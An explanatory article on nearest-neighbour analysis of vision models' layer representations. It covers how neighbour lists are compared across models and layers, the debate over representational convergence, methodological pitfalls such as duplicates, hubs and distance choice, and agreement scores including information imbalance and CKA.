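# Nearest-neighbour analysis of how vision models process images

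## What a neighbour list shows, and the question it is used to answer

Nearest-neighbour analysis is a way to study what happens inside a vision model, a neural network that takes images as input. The network's first layer performs a calculation on the pixels, and each later layer performs one on the output of the layer before it. The last layer produces the output needed for the model's task, such as a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. At every layer, the image is represented by a list of numbers, called its representation at that layer. An image's nearest neighbours are the images whose lists are most similar to its own. A researcher can look up an image's neighbours at each layer to see which images the model represents as similar at that stage of processing. Doing the same in a second model shows whether its stages resemble those of the first.

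The method needs a trained model, a fixed set of images to search (the image pool), a distance measure and a number k of neighbours to keep. The k images in the pool closest to the chosen image (the query) form its neighbourhood. The search itself uses no labels or further training.

### One photograph at three depths

A preprint from January 2026 prints neighbour lists for four vision models, drawn from a pool of 100,000 images. One of its queries is a photograph of geese on grass. At the second layer of each model, the neighbours are lawns and various animals, with backgrounds that match the query in colour. By the middle layers, DINOv2's neighbours are all birds, though of different kinds. The other three models still have other animals among the neighbours, and ViT and ConvNeXt both include a picture of two frisbee players, presumably because of the lawn. At the second-to-last layer,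 the neighbours in every model except iGPT are all the right species of bird, and their backgrounds vary a little more than before.

The query and the pool are the same for all of these lists, so any change in the list comes from the layer or the model. A second query, a flower, gives a similar sequence. In the early layers, its neighbours share its colour and shape and include fruit, butterflies and mushrooms. In the middle layers, they are nearly all flowers, of several colours. At the end, they are flowers of the same species, and many of the same photographs appear in the lists for three of the models. In iGPT, one butterfly is among the neighbours at all three depths.

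These few chosen pictures prove nothing about the other images in the pool, but they show what kind of evidence a neighbour list is. The list contains only images, and a person looking at it supplies descriptions such as "lawns" and "the right species". Its length is also fixed, so a query that resembles nothing in the pool still gets k neighbours, and the list alone does not include their distances from the query.

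### Why neighbours and not the numbers themselves

Two models' representations cannot be meaningfully compared number by number, because nothing in training ties a given property of an image to a given position in the list. The largest model in *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) and the 48-layer version of iGPT in *Generative Pretraining from Pixels* (Chen, Radford and colleagues) both use representations of 1,536 numbers, but the 200th number in one has no more to do with the 200th in the other than with any other number in that list. When the lists differ in length, a comparison by position is not defined.

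Distances between images avoid this problem. Write f(x) for the representation of image x in one model, and suppose that a second model has the same arrangement of images, only turned, enlarged and shifted:

$$g(x) = c\,Q f(x) + b$$

Here Q is a rotation, c a positive number and b a fixed shift. A rotation leaves lengths alone and the shift cancels when one representation is subtracted from another, so for any two images x and y

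$$\lVert g(x) - g(y)\rVert = c\,\lVert f(x) - f(y)\rVert .$$

Every distance grows or shrinks by the same factor, so the order of the images by distance stays the same. Both models therefore have identical neighbour lists, even though their numbers may look completely different.

Stretching a single axis can change which image is nearest. If the query is at (0, 0), image A at (3, 0) and image B at (0, 2), the nearest neighbour is B. Doubling the second coordinate of every image moves B to (0, 4), which makes A the nearest. The stretch loses no information, since halving the coordinate restores the original, but it changes the neighbour list. Neighbour lists therefore show which differences between images are large at a layer, not every difference present there, so two layers can hold the same information and still produce different neighbour lists.

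### From image search to a claim about all capable models

Researchers looked at neighbours in a late layer as soon as large image classifiers began to work. In 2012, Krizhevsky and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on 1.2 million photographs from 1,000 classes. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, shows five test images beside the training images closest to them in the last hidden layer, measured by Euclidean distance between the 4,096 numbers that layer produces for each image. The figure was meant to illustrate what the network could do, and it covered one layer of one model.

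Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, examined the layers of a similar network. For a single feature map (the output of one learned filter across the image), they collected the nine strongest responses in a large set of photographs, rather than searching for neighbours, and projected each response back to the pixels that caused it. The maps in layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour, those in layer 3 to textures such as mesh, those in layer 4 to more specific things such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and those in layer 5 to whole objects in varying poses. This is the origin of the standard picture of a vision model, in which early layers respond to simple visual properties and late layers to objects. The picture came from networks of one architecture with one kind of training, and whether it holds for others has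 to be tested.

In one of their examples, the nine patches for a map in layer 5 seemed to have little in common, but the projection showed that the map was responding to the grass in the background, not the objects in front. Someone reading a neighbour list tends to name the main object in the images, but the network may have grouped them by something else.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) use nearest neighbours as evidence for their hypothesis that neural networks with different training objectives, data and even kinds of input are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". In one test, they took 78 vision models and measured the average share of nearest neighbours that two models have in common on a collection of photographs of places. They also graded each model on a set of visual tasks. The models that solved many of the tasks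 had similar neighbours, while the weak models differed more from one another. In a second test, they used photographs paired with captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours among the captions matched a vision model's neighbours among the photographs.

Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect this. Each task a model must solve rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a model that solves many tasks. Larger models can also form a wider range of representations, so two of them are more likely to both reach the best one. One limit the researchers concede is that different sensors pick up different things. Touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour, so a model trained on touch could hardly match one trained on images in every respect.

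The hypothesis is still disputed, and much of the disagreement is about the measurement. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the test with images and captions and reports that the link between a language model's ability and its alignment with vision models weakens as the pool grows beyond the original 1,024 pairs. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes the low overlap in large pools at least partly to the fixed number of neighbours, since the ten nearest images in a million cover a much smaller neighbourhood than the ten nearest in a thousand. It also ranks neighbour overlap near the bottom of a scale of criteria for agreement, while the convergence that the hypothesis claims would be at the top. According to *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), the trend persists in newer models when the captions are clean and informative, but agreement between a vision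 model and a language model stays well below agreement between two models of the same kind.

Neighbours have become a common measure in this literature. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), which extends the question to models that predict how a scene changes after an action, uses them on the grounds that coordinates differ from model to model while distances stay consistent. That consistency has been observed but is not guaranteed. Huh and colleagues recount an experiment by Moschella and others that provides part of the support for it. Moschella and others described each text by its similarities to other texts, which let them connect an encoder trained in English to a decoder trained in French.

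### The same end, by the same way?

The reasons Huh and colleagues give apply to the representation a model uses to solve its tasks, and leave open how the model arrives at it. They also cite older experiments on early layers. Lenc and Vedaldi joined the first layers of one convolutional network to the later layers of another through a small trained connection, and found that early layers were more interchangeable than late ones. Even if two models began and ended alike, they could still process an image differently in between.

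The preprint of January 2026 takes up this question and illustrates it with objects that can be sorted by shape and then colour, or by colour and then shape. Suppose there are four red cubes, four blue cubes, four red balls and four blue balls. Both procedures end with the same four piles, but the piles differ halfway through. Sorting by shape first puts each red cube with the seven other cubes, while sorting by colour first puts it with the seven other red objects. Only the three other red cubes are with it in both cases. To tell the procedures apart, one has to look at the piles before the sorting is finished. Similarly, a neighbour list at a middle layer shows which images a vision model groups together partway through its processing.

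The comparison is imperfect because a person sorting blocks does one thing at a time and never undoes a pile, whereas a layer can change the arrangement by colour and by shape at once, and a later layer can discard a grouping that an earlier one made. A neighbour list also records only the arrangement after a layer, not the operation that the layer carried out, and different calculations can produce the same arrangement. If two models' lists differ halfway through, their intermediate stages differ, but the models may still calculate differently when their lists agree.

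The answer matters for applying an explanation of one model to another. If capable models share their intermediate stages, findings about the middle of one network are a fair first guess about another, whereas if they share only the final stage, each network needs its own study. The preprint also mentions shared vulnerabilities, which common stages might reveal. Overall, it finds that layers at the same relative depth (a layer's position as a fraction of the total number of layers) resemble each other most, but that strong differences remain.

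### The four models

The preprint's main comparison uses four models, which differ in architecture (the kind of computation they perform) and training objective (what training rewards).

| Model | Architecture | Training objective | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | transformer | naming the class of an image | 304 million |
| ConvNeXt | convolutional network | naming the class of an image | 350 million |
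| DINOv2 | transformer | matching a teacher network, without labels | 1,136 million |
| iGPT | transformer | predicting the next pixel, without labels | 1,362 million |

A convolutional network such as ConvNeXt passes small filters over the image, so each number in a layer depends on a small region of the layer before. Information from distant parts of the image is combined only after several layers. A transformer uses attention, which lets each part of the input draw on every other part within a single layer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence, and showed that it could classify images very well without any convolution. ViT and ConvNeXt both learn to name classes, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of architecture.

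DINOv2 uses the ViT architecture and learns without class labels. Its training uses two networks, a student and a teacher, which receive different crops of the same photograph. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's output, and the teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's earlier ones. Some patches are also hidden from the student, which has to match what the teacher computes for them. Oquab and colleagues added a loss term that penalises small distances between each image in a training batch and its nearest neighbour in that batch, which spreads the representations out. The spacing that a neighbour search finds in DINOv2 is therefore partly a result of this term.

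iGPT treats an image as a row of pixels, read line by line, and predicts each pixel from those before it. To keep the row short, Chen and colleagues reduced the colours to a palette of 512 and shrank the images, to 32 or 48 pixels a side for the 48-layer version. They found the representations most useful for classification in the middle of the network rather than near its end. They tentatively suggest that the first half gathers information from the surrounding pixels into a more global representation, which the second half uses to predict the next pixel. A late layer of iGPT therefore serves a different purpose from a late layer of ViT, which makes its odd neighbours for the geese and the flower less surprising. The coarse input may also contribute, because fine detail that separates one species from another can be lost at 32 pixels a side.

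Comparing four models is not enough to separate all these influences. DINOv2 differs from ViT in objective, training data and, by a factor of almost four, size. iGPT also differs from the other three in resolution. The preprint includes more models and sizes in an appendix. It describes its work as primarily empirical and descriptive, and does not claim that the observed convergence is optimal or that a good vision model has to work that way.

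## Choosing the images, layers and distance

Anyone who makes nearest-neighbour lists has to decide which images to search, which layers to read, how to get a single vector from a layer's output and how to measure distance. Each decision can change the lists even though the model stays the same. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026) uses a pool of 100,000 photographs for its printed neighbour lists and one of 10,000 for its scores.

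### What the pool contains

A nearest-neighbour list always has k places, so its content depends on which images are in the pool. *Back into Plato's Cave* reports that pairs of vision models shared between 48% and 68% of their ten nearest neighbours when the pool held one ImageNet photograph per class, and between 73% and 82% when it held twenty. With twenty per class, every model could fill its list with images of the query's own class, and the models largely agreed on those. The smaller pool forced them to fill the list from other classes, and they differed more on which of those images were closest.

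Both kinds of pool are valid, but one with few images per class tests how models arrange different kinds of thing, while one with many mostly tests whether they recognise the same kinds. In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020) took 300 images from each of 300 classes and set k to 30, so images from a query's own class could easily fill its list of neighbours. Mahaut and Baroni's pool comes from ImageNet-21K, which has 14 million photographs in 21,841 classes, some with fewer than ten images. A sample of 10,000 from thousands of classes can include only one or a few images from each, so their scores probably depend heavily on how the models arrange different classes.

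### Photographs from the training data

If the pool includes images from a classifier's training data, the neighbour lists may reflect labels that the classifier has memorised. Doimo and colleagues used ImageNet training images with networks trained on ImageNet, so their results describe photographs whose classes the networks had already learned.

Mahaut and Baroni used validation images, which they say the classifiers did not see during training. But ImageNet-21K has no official validation set. Ridnik, Ben-Baruch and colleagues created one in *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (2021) by setting aside 50 images per class. A model trained on the full collection would have seen these images, so whether the claim is true depends on which trained versions of ViT and ConvNeXt Mahaut and Baroni downloaded.

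For DINOv2, an overlap is almost certain. Oquab and colleagues put all 14,197,086 images of ImageNet-22k, the same collection under another name, into the training data. They then searched the web for similar photographs and added the four closest matches for each image in ImageNet-22k and 32 for each training image in ImageNet-1k, the subset with 1,000 classes. The originals and these matches make up 79% of DINOv2's 142 million training images. The researchers removed near-duplicates of their test benchmark images, but ImageNet-22k was not one of those benchmarks.

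DINOv2's training used no labels, but it did teach the model to tell these particular photographs apart. It is unclear how much this affects its neighbour lists. One could check by repeating the search with images from outside the training data. Oquab and colleagues list iNaturalist (plants and animals) and Places-205 (scenes) as collections they used only for evaluation. Food-101, which Mahaut and Baroni use as an unfamiliar dataset in another experiment, is less suitable because DINOv2's training data include a million web images selected for their similarity to it.

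### Duplicates

The neighbour lists for the flower show some photographs more than once because ImageNet-21K contains copies, some of them smaller and with a white border. Two identical files have identical representations at every layer of every model, so the distance between them is zero whatever the model has learned. In a list of ten, one identical copy of the query guarantees that two models agree on at least 10% of the list, and four guarantee at least 40%. A score based only on the first neighbour is affected most, because the copy is then the whole list.

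The number of duplicate images depends on the collection. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), earlier work found 797 validation images of ImageNet-1k that also appear in its training set. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017) reports near-duplicates in the training set for 890 of the 50,000 validation images. If 2% of a pool's images had one copy each, the copies would add at most 0.002 to the average overlap at k = 10, which is negligible. Collections from the web can contain a much larger share of duplicates. *Back into Plato's Cave* started with 3.58 million Wikipedia images and had 2.49 million left after removing duplicates.

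They found the duplicates with a perceptual hash, a short code that changes little when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. It converts the image to grey, shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels and keeps the 64 numbers that describe its coarsest patterns of light and dark. Each number becomes a 1 if it is above the median and a 0 otherwise. Two images count as duplicates if their codes differ in at most two of the 64 positions. At least one near-duplicate still remained in another of their pools, which had 15 million images.

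For DINOv2's training data, Oquab and colleagues instead used a neural network trained to detect copies. They linked images with a cosine similarity above 0.6 and kept one image from each linked group. This can catch copies that a hash misses, but the threshold is a matter of judgement, and a loose one also removes photographs that are similar but not copies. Removing duplicates with one of the models under comparison would be a mistake, because it would thin out that model's neighbourhoods more than the others'.

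Photographs of the same thing are harder to deal with. In ImageNet-1k's planetarium class, 68% of the validation images show one building in Buenos Aires. Different models may return the same neighbours for these images because the building is the same, not because the models represent planetariums in a similar way.

### Which layers to compare

Mahaut and Baroni print neighbours from the second and second-to-last layers to avoid effects of what they call tokenization (converting pixels or patches into vectors at the start of the model) and detokenization (converting the final representation into an output, such as class scores). Two classifiers with the same classes may agree at the last layer partly because their outputs must have the same format. Moving one layer inwards reduces such effects, but the conversion may take more than one layer. If Chen and colleagues are right, the whole second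 half of iGPT works towards predicting the next pixel.

Models also differ in their number of layers. The ViT in the comparison has 24 and DINOv2 has 40, so layer 12 of ViT has the same relative depth as layer 20 of DINOv2. Layer 10 of ViT, at a relative depth of 0.417, has no exact match in DINOv2, where the closest is layer 17, at 0.425. The second layer is at 0.08 in ViT and 0.05 in DINOv2, so the lists labelled "early" come from slightly different depths.

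Relative depth is easy to calculate for any model, but it counts every layer as an equal share of the processing. Doimo and colleagues compared convolutional networks at the layers that reduce the resolution of the internal grid. In ResNet152, which has 152 layers, three of these are layers 34, 142 and 151, or 22%, 93% and 99% of the way through. Matching networks by relative depth would therefore pair quite different layers. ViT keeps the same number of patches throughout, so it has no such layers to match.

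Huh and colleagues searched all pairs of layers for the pair that agreed most. This can show that two models agree somewhere, but not that they agree at the same stage. The best of many scores also tends to be high partly by luck.

Whichever rule a study uses, a single layer may be unrepresentative. Mahaut and Baroni found that ConvNeXt's neighbourhoods change irregularly from one layer to the next, so its middle layer may differ from the layers on either side. They report scores for all layers in an appendix.

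### One vector per image

A transformer layer produces one vector for each patch. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, the largest DINOv2 model produces 256 patch vectors of 1,536 numbers each. It also produces a class token, an extra vector that gathers information from all the patches through attention. A neighbour search needs one vector per image, so the researcher has to use the class token, average the patch vectors, or join them end to end into one vector of 393,216 numbers.

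The class token is a natural choice for the late layers of DINOv2, because part of the training compares the student's class token with the teacher's. *Back into Plato's Cave* uses it at every layer, but it is less suitable in early layers. Before the first attention step, the class token is the same for every image, so all distances are zero. After one or two layers, it has still had little chance to gather information about the image, so poor neighbours at that depth may be due more to the class token than to the layer. ConvNeXt has no class token, so a comparison that includes it needs another method for at least that model.

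Averaging works for all of these models but discards the order of the patches. For example, if an image has two patches, each described by one number, the images (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same average, 0.5, but give different vectors when their patches are joined end to end. Joining therefore favours neighbours with the same layout, so a bird on the left may be far from a similar bird on the right. Doimo and colleagues compared the full output of each layer, which can contain hundreds of thousands of numbers.

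In *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025) compared the options directly, but on text. They gave English sentences and their Italian translations to the language model DeepSeek-V3 and measured how well a sentence's neighbours predicted those of its translation. Averaging over many tokens (the pieces into which the model divides text) worked better than joining the tokens end to end or using the last token alone. They suggest that averaging removes information about position that is irrelevant to meaning. Because of this result, they also used averages for images. Removing information about position is less clearly an advantage in the early layers of a vision model, because those layers may represent the layout of the picture.

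When Oquab and colleagues trained linear classifiers on DINOv2, they tried the class token both alone and together with the average of the patch tokens, and kept whichever gave the higher accuracy. The option that works better for a classifier may not be the better one for a neighbour search, because a distance includes every number, even the unhelpful ones that a classifier can learn to ignore.

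Mahaut and Baroni do not specify how they obtained one vector per image. This affects their observation that the dogs among the middle-layer neighbours are often in the same position as the dog in the query. The observation is more informative about the models if they averaged the patch vectors than if they concatenated them, because concatenation itself favours such matches.

### Distance and search

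Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two vectors. Cosine similarity measures only the angle between them and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Mahaut and Baroni used cosine similarity for their neighbour lists, and Doimo and colleagues used Euclidean distance. The two measures can give different nearest neighbours. If the query is at (1, 0), image A at (3, 0) and image B at (1, 1), then B is nearest by Euclidean distance (1, compared with 2 for A), but A is nearest by cosine similarity because it lies in the same direction as the query. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so it is a good choice if length reflects something irrelevant, such as how strongly a layer responds overall, but it loses information if length is meaningful.

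Cosine also depends on where the origin is. Adding 10 to the second coordinate of all three images doesn't change the Euclidean distances, but it makes B the nearest by cosine as well. Two models that differ only by such a shift may therefore have different cosine neighbours. Subtracting the pool's average vector from every representation removes the shift.

If every vector is first scaled to length one, the choice no longer matters, because then

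$$\lVert a-b\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a,b)$$

and both measures put the images in the same order. Standardising each coordinate separately stretches some axes more than others, so it can still change the neighbours.

A few coordinates with extreme values can dominate either measure. Huh and colleagues therefore capped large values at the 95th percentile, and *Back into Plato's Cave* does the same. The main text of that paper describes scaling the vectors to length one and then capping, while its appendix gives the opposite order. Capping changes a vector's length, so the equation above no longer holds if capping comes last. Capping also erases any real differences between values above the limit. Running the search with and without capping shows how much the lists depend on a few coordinates.

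Exact search compares every image with every other. That means about 50 million distances for 10,000 images and about 5 billion for 100,000, which is still practical. To search more than a billion web images, Oquab and colleagues used an approximate method that compresses the vectors and examines only part of the collection. Approximation lowers agreement scores. If a search misses 5% of the true neighbours in each of two identical spaces, and the misses are independent, the two neighbour lists share only about 90% of their entries. *DADApy* (Glielmo, Macocco and colleagues, 2022) describes software that saves memory by storing only the distances from each image to a chosen number of neighbours, and that can handle a million points or more.

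### Hubs

Even with a clean pool and an exact search, a few images, called hubs, can take up a large share of the places in the neighbour lists. They are easy to find by counting how many lists each image appears in. With n images and k places in each list, there are nk places in total, so the average count is always k. A maximum count far above k, or a large number of images with a count of zero, indicates hubs.

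Doimo and colleagues found an extreme case at layer 34 of ResNet152, using a pool of 90,000 images and k = 30. The ten most frequent images appeared in almost half of the neighbourhoods (presumably an average across the ten), and one appeared in 75,663 of them, about 2,500 times the expected count. Most of these hubs were plain pictures, such as dots or blobs on an almost uniform background. Someone who saw only the neighbour lists might conclude that the layer represents thousands of different photographs as similar to a blob.

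Hubs arise because some images are closer to the centre of the pool than others. Put the centre at zero, fix an image x and let y be a random other image. Their average squared distance is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-y\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert y\rVert^2 .$$

The second term is the same for every x, so an image near the centre is closer to the other images on average. In two dimensions this hardly matters, because an image at the edge of a large pool usually has neighbours at the edge that are much closer to it than the centre is. In many dimensions, distances become more alike. If the D coordinates are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the standard deviation of the squared distances is √(2/D) times their average. It equals the average for D = 2 and is a tenth of the average for D = 200. The nearest images are then not much closer than the rest,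 so a central image's small advantage is enough to put it in many nearest-neighbour lists.

The relevant dimension is the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe how the images vary. It can be far smaller than the length of the vectors. Doimo and colleagues report that it peaks at about layer 34, where the hubs are most extreme.

Hubs can also create agreement between models. Suppose two spaces have the same ten hubs, each in half of the lists, but are otherwise unrelated. An image's two lists would then share 2.5 hubs on average, which is 8% of a list of 30.

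One correction, local scaling, adjusts each distance for how close the two images are to their own neighbours. If s(x) is the distance from x to its k-th neighbour, the adjusted distance is

$$d'(x,y) = \frac{d(x,y)^2}{s(x)\,s(y)} .$$

Suppose a hub is at distance 8 from the query and an ordinary image is at distance 9. Because the hub is close to everything, its s is only 6, while s is 9 for both the query and the ordinary image. The adjusted distances are then 1.19 for the hub and 1.00 for the ordinary image, so the ordinary image is now closer to the query.

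A stricter correction keeps a neighbour only if the query is also in that neighbour's own list. The image that appears in 75,663 lists has only 30 neighbours in its own, so it could remain in at most 30. But this correction leaves some queries with few neighbours or none.

Both corrections change what counts as a neighbour, and they can hide a real property of the layer. The plain images at the centre of ResNet152's layer 34 are part of how that layer arranges photographs, so hub counts are worth reporting alongside any corrected lists. Mahaut and Baroni give no such counts. A hub count for iGPT would help explain why the butterfly appears among the flower's neighbours at all three depths, since it may be a hub that also appears in thousands of other lists.

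## Scoring how far two layers agree on neighbours

With 10,000 images in the pool, every layer has 10,000 neighbour lists, too many to compare by eye, so researchers reduce the comparison of two layers to a score. Neighbourhood overlap and information imbalance depend only on which images are near which. Two older scores, CKA and RSA, depend on the relations between all pairs of images. The four scores can give very different results for the same two layers.

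In the formulas below, A and B are two spaces. A space consists of one layer's representations of the n images in the pool, together with a distance measure. The two layers can belong to the same model or to different models, as long as the images are the same.

### Neighbourhood overlap

Doimo and colleagues introduced neighbourhood overlap to compare the layers of a network. For each image, one lists the k nearest neighbours in A and in B, counts the images that are in both lists and divides by k. The score is the average over all images:

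$$O_k(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

Here N_k^A(i) is the set of the k images nearest to image i in A, and the vertical bars give the number of images this set shares with the corresponding set in B. The overlap is 1 if every image has the same neighbours in both spaces and 0 if no image has any neighbours in common. If the two spaces order the images independently, the expected overlap is k/(n − 1), because each neighbour in A has that chance of also being a neighbour in B. For ten neighbours in a pool of 10,000 images, that is about 0.001. Huh and colleagues used mutual k-nearest-neighbour alignment, which applies the same formula to two models.

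A variant called Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct images across the two lists. If two lists of ten share five images, the overlap is 5/10 = 0.5 and the Jaccard similarity is 5/15 = 0.33. For a single image, a higher overlap always means a higher Jaccard similarity, but two comparisons with the same average overlap can have different average Jaccard similarities. Suppose every image shares five of its ten neighbours in one comparison, while in a second comparison half the images share all ten and the rest share none. The average overlap is 0.5 in both, but the average Jaccard similarity is 0.33 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

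Overlap does not account for distances, the order of the images within a list or anything outside the list. An image that is tenth in A and eleventh in B counts as lost, just like one that falls to place 9,000. Acevedo and colleagues think such near misses explain why the overlap between English sentences and their Italian translations never rose above about 0.4 in DeepSeek-V3, even in the layers where the two languages were most alike. That may be right, but an overlap of 0.4 does not show how far the other 60% of neighbours moved.

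The researcher also has to choose k. Glielmo and colleagues, who describe the DADApy software, report that the choice makes little difference in practice as long as k is much smaller than the pool.

### Information imbalance

Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*, proposed a score that has a direction. It uses ranks instead of lists. If one sorts all the other images by their distance from image i, the nearest has rank 1 and the farthest has rank n − 1. To find out how well A predicts B, one takes each image's nearest neighbour in A, looks up its rank in B and averages these ranks:

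$$\Delta(A\to B) = \frac{2}{n}\,\langle r^B \mid r^A = 1\rangle$$

Here r^A and r^B are the ranks of one image relative to another in A and in B. The angle brackets denote an average, which the condition after the bar restricts to pairs in which the second image is the first one's nearest neighbour in A.

If every image has the same nearest neighbour in A and B, all the ranks are 1 and the score is 2/n, its lowest possible value. For 10,000 images this is 0.0002. If the spaces are independent, an image's nearest neighbour in A is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n − 1 in B. The mean of these ranks is n/2, so the expected score is 1, which is why the formula has a factor of 2. The score exceeds 1 if neighbours in A tend to be farther apart in B than two random images. Acevedo and colleagues divide by n − 1 instead of n, which makes no practical difference in a large pool.

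Because Δ(A→B) and Δ(B→A) start from different neighbours, they can differ. Glielmo and colleagues distinguish four cases:

| Δ(A→B) | Δ(B→A) | Relation between the spaces |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | near 0 | equivalent |
| near 1 | near 1 | independent |
| near 0 | near 1 | A contains the information in B, but not the reverse |
| intermediate | about the same | each shares part of its information with the other |

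Random points in three dimensions, spread a tenth as widely along z as along x and y, illustrate the first three cases. Distances based on x and y alone are practically equivalent to distances based on all three coordinates. The full space contains the information in x, while x and y are independent of each other. For the fourth case, the points have four equally spread coordinates, and the comparison is between two sets of three coordinates that share two.

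Some researchers average the scores for the two directions. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) does so because most of its results were symmetric, with values around 0.5. Averaging loses little in that case, but in general it discards the difference between the directions, which is the reason for using a directed score. For example, 0.1 and 0.9 have the same average as 0.5 and 0.5, but the first pair means that one space predicts the other and not the reverse, while the second means that each predicts the other moderately well.

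### Six points on a parabola

Acevedo and colleagues mention the parabola y = x² as a simple one-sided relation, in which x determines y but y does not determine the sign of x. In this example, A contains the six points −3.1, −2, −1, 0.9, 1.9 and 3, and B contains their squares. The table labels each point in both A and B by its value of x.

| x | y = x² | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Shared | Rank in B of the nearest in A | Rank in A of the nearest in B |
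|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3.1 | 9.61 | −2, −1 | 3, −2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| −2 | 4 | −1, −3.1 | 1.9, −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| −1 | 1 | −2, 0.9 | 0.9, 1.9 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.9, −1 | −1, 1.9 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.9 | 3.61 | 0.9, 3 | −2, −1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.9, 0.9 | −3.1, −2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

In the first row, the nearest point to −3.1 in A is −2. That point has rank 2 in B, where 3 is closer because its square is 9. In the other direction, the nearest point in B is 3, which has rank 5 in A because it is the farthest point there.

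The lists share 5 of their 12 places, so the overlap at k = 2 is 5/12, or 0.42. The chance level is 2/5, or 0.40, so going by the overlap the two spaces seem almost unrelated. The ranks in B add up to 15 and those in A to 22, which gives

$$\Delta(A\to B) = \frac{2}{6}\cdot\frac{15}{6} = 0.83, \qquad \Delta(B\to A) = \frac{2}{6}\cdot\frac{22}{6} = 1.22 .$$

As expected, A predicts B better than B predicts A. The second value is above 1 because the sample is so small that each point's nearest neighbour in B always has the opposite sign, which often puts it far away in A.

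Six points are too few to draw a conclusion from, since random rankings of six points often give scores 0.2 above or below 1. The result is clearer with many points spread evenly from −3 to 3. About half of the points then share a sign with their nearest neighbour in B, and Δ(B→A) settles near 0.67, while Δ(A→B) approaches 0. The overlap for small k is about 0.5, which correctly indicates that the spaces have something in common, but it would be the same if A and B were swapped.

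### How to read an imbalance

An imbalance is an average rank, so very different situations can give the same score. In a pool of 10,000, a score of 0.2 means an average rank of 1,000. Every image's nearest neighbour may have a rank of about 1,000 in the other space, or 80% of them may have rank 1 while the rest have random ranks. Even a score close to 0 doesn't guarantee that the two spaces share neighbour lists. If every nearest neighbour in A has rank 100 in B, the score is only 0.02, but none of them is among the ten nearest in B.

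The score also ignores every neighbour in the predicting space except the first. Two layers get the best possible score if each image has the same nearest neighbour in both, even if its second to tenth neighbours are all different.

Neighbours reflect only the large differences between images, so the imbalance is an imperfect measure of how much information a layer holds. In the three-dimensional example of Glielmo and colleagues, the space with only x and y has lost z completely, but the imbalance is close to 0 in both directions because z had little effect on the distances. A layer that shrinks a property without erasing it can also look poorer than it is. Mahaut and Baroni interpret the asymmetry between DINOv2 and the other models as a sign that DINOv2's late layers hold more information, but testing whether a layer has really lost information requires another method, such as a linear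 probe, a simple classifier trained to read the property from the representations.

### CKA and RSA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from a table with one row and one column for each image. Each entry is the dot product of two images' representations, after subtracting the pool's average representation from both. If K̄_A and K̄_B are the tables for the two spaces, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\langle \bar K_A, \bar K_B\rangle}{\lVert \bar K_A\rVert\,\lVert \bar K_B\rVert} .$$

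This score is the cosine similarity of the two tables, with each table treated as one long vector. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, lists the distances between all pairs of images in each space and correlates the two lists. It often uses Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the distances. Both scores stay the same if the two layers are swapped.

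CKA and RSA differ most from the neighbour scores when two models share a coarse division but no detail. Suppose a pool has 5,000 dark and 5,000 light images. Both models place the two groups far apart, but they arrange the images within each group independently. CKA is then close to 1, provided the gap between the groups is large compared with the spread within them. RSA with Spearman correlation is 0.75. The imbalance is 0.5 in both directions, because an image's nearest neighbour in A can have any of the first 4,999 ranks in B. The overlap at k = 10 is 0.002. All of these values are correct, and they differ because each score gives a different weight to the division into dark and light, which is all the models agree on. Real photographs can show a similar division. Doimo and colleagues found that ImageNet images, compared by their pixels, fall into two main groups, roughly the light images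 and the dark ones.

CKA and neighbourhood overlap differ mainly in the range of distances they depend on. Doimo and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that replaces the dot product with a function that falls quickly to almost zero as distance increases, so only close pairs contribute. The results were quantitatively similar to those from neighbourhood overlap.

### Tests on artificial data

Acevedo and colleagues compared the four scores on artificial data, where they knew what the two spaces had in common. Each test used 2,500 points. In the first, every point in space X consisted of ten independent, normally distributed numbers, and space Y was a noisy transformation of X:

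$$Y = BX + \varepsilon$$

The matrix B mixes the ten numbers, and ε is random noise. The researchers raised the rank of B, the number of independent directions it preserves, from 1 to 10. At rank 1, Y contains a single weighted sum of the numbers in X, plus noise. At rank 10, only the noise separates the two spaces. The three symmetric scores tracked how much of X was left in Y, but by definition they have the same value in both directions, so only information imbalance showed that X predicts Y better than Y predicts X. The test confirms that this asymmetry has the correct direction when the answer is known.

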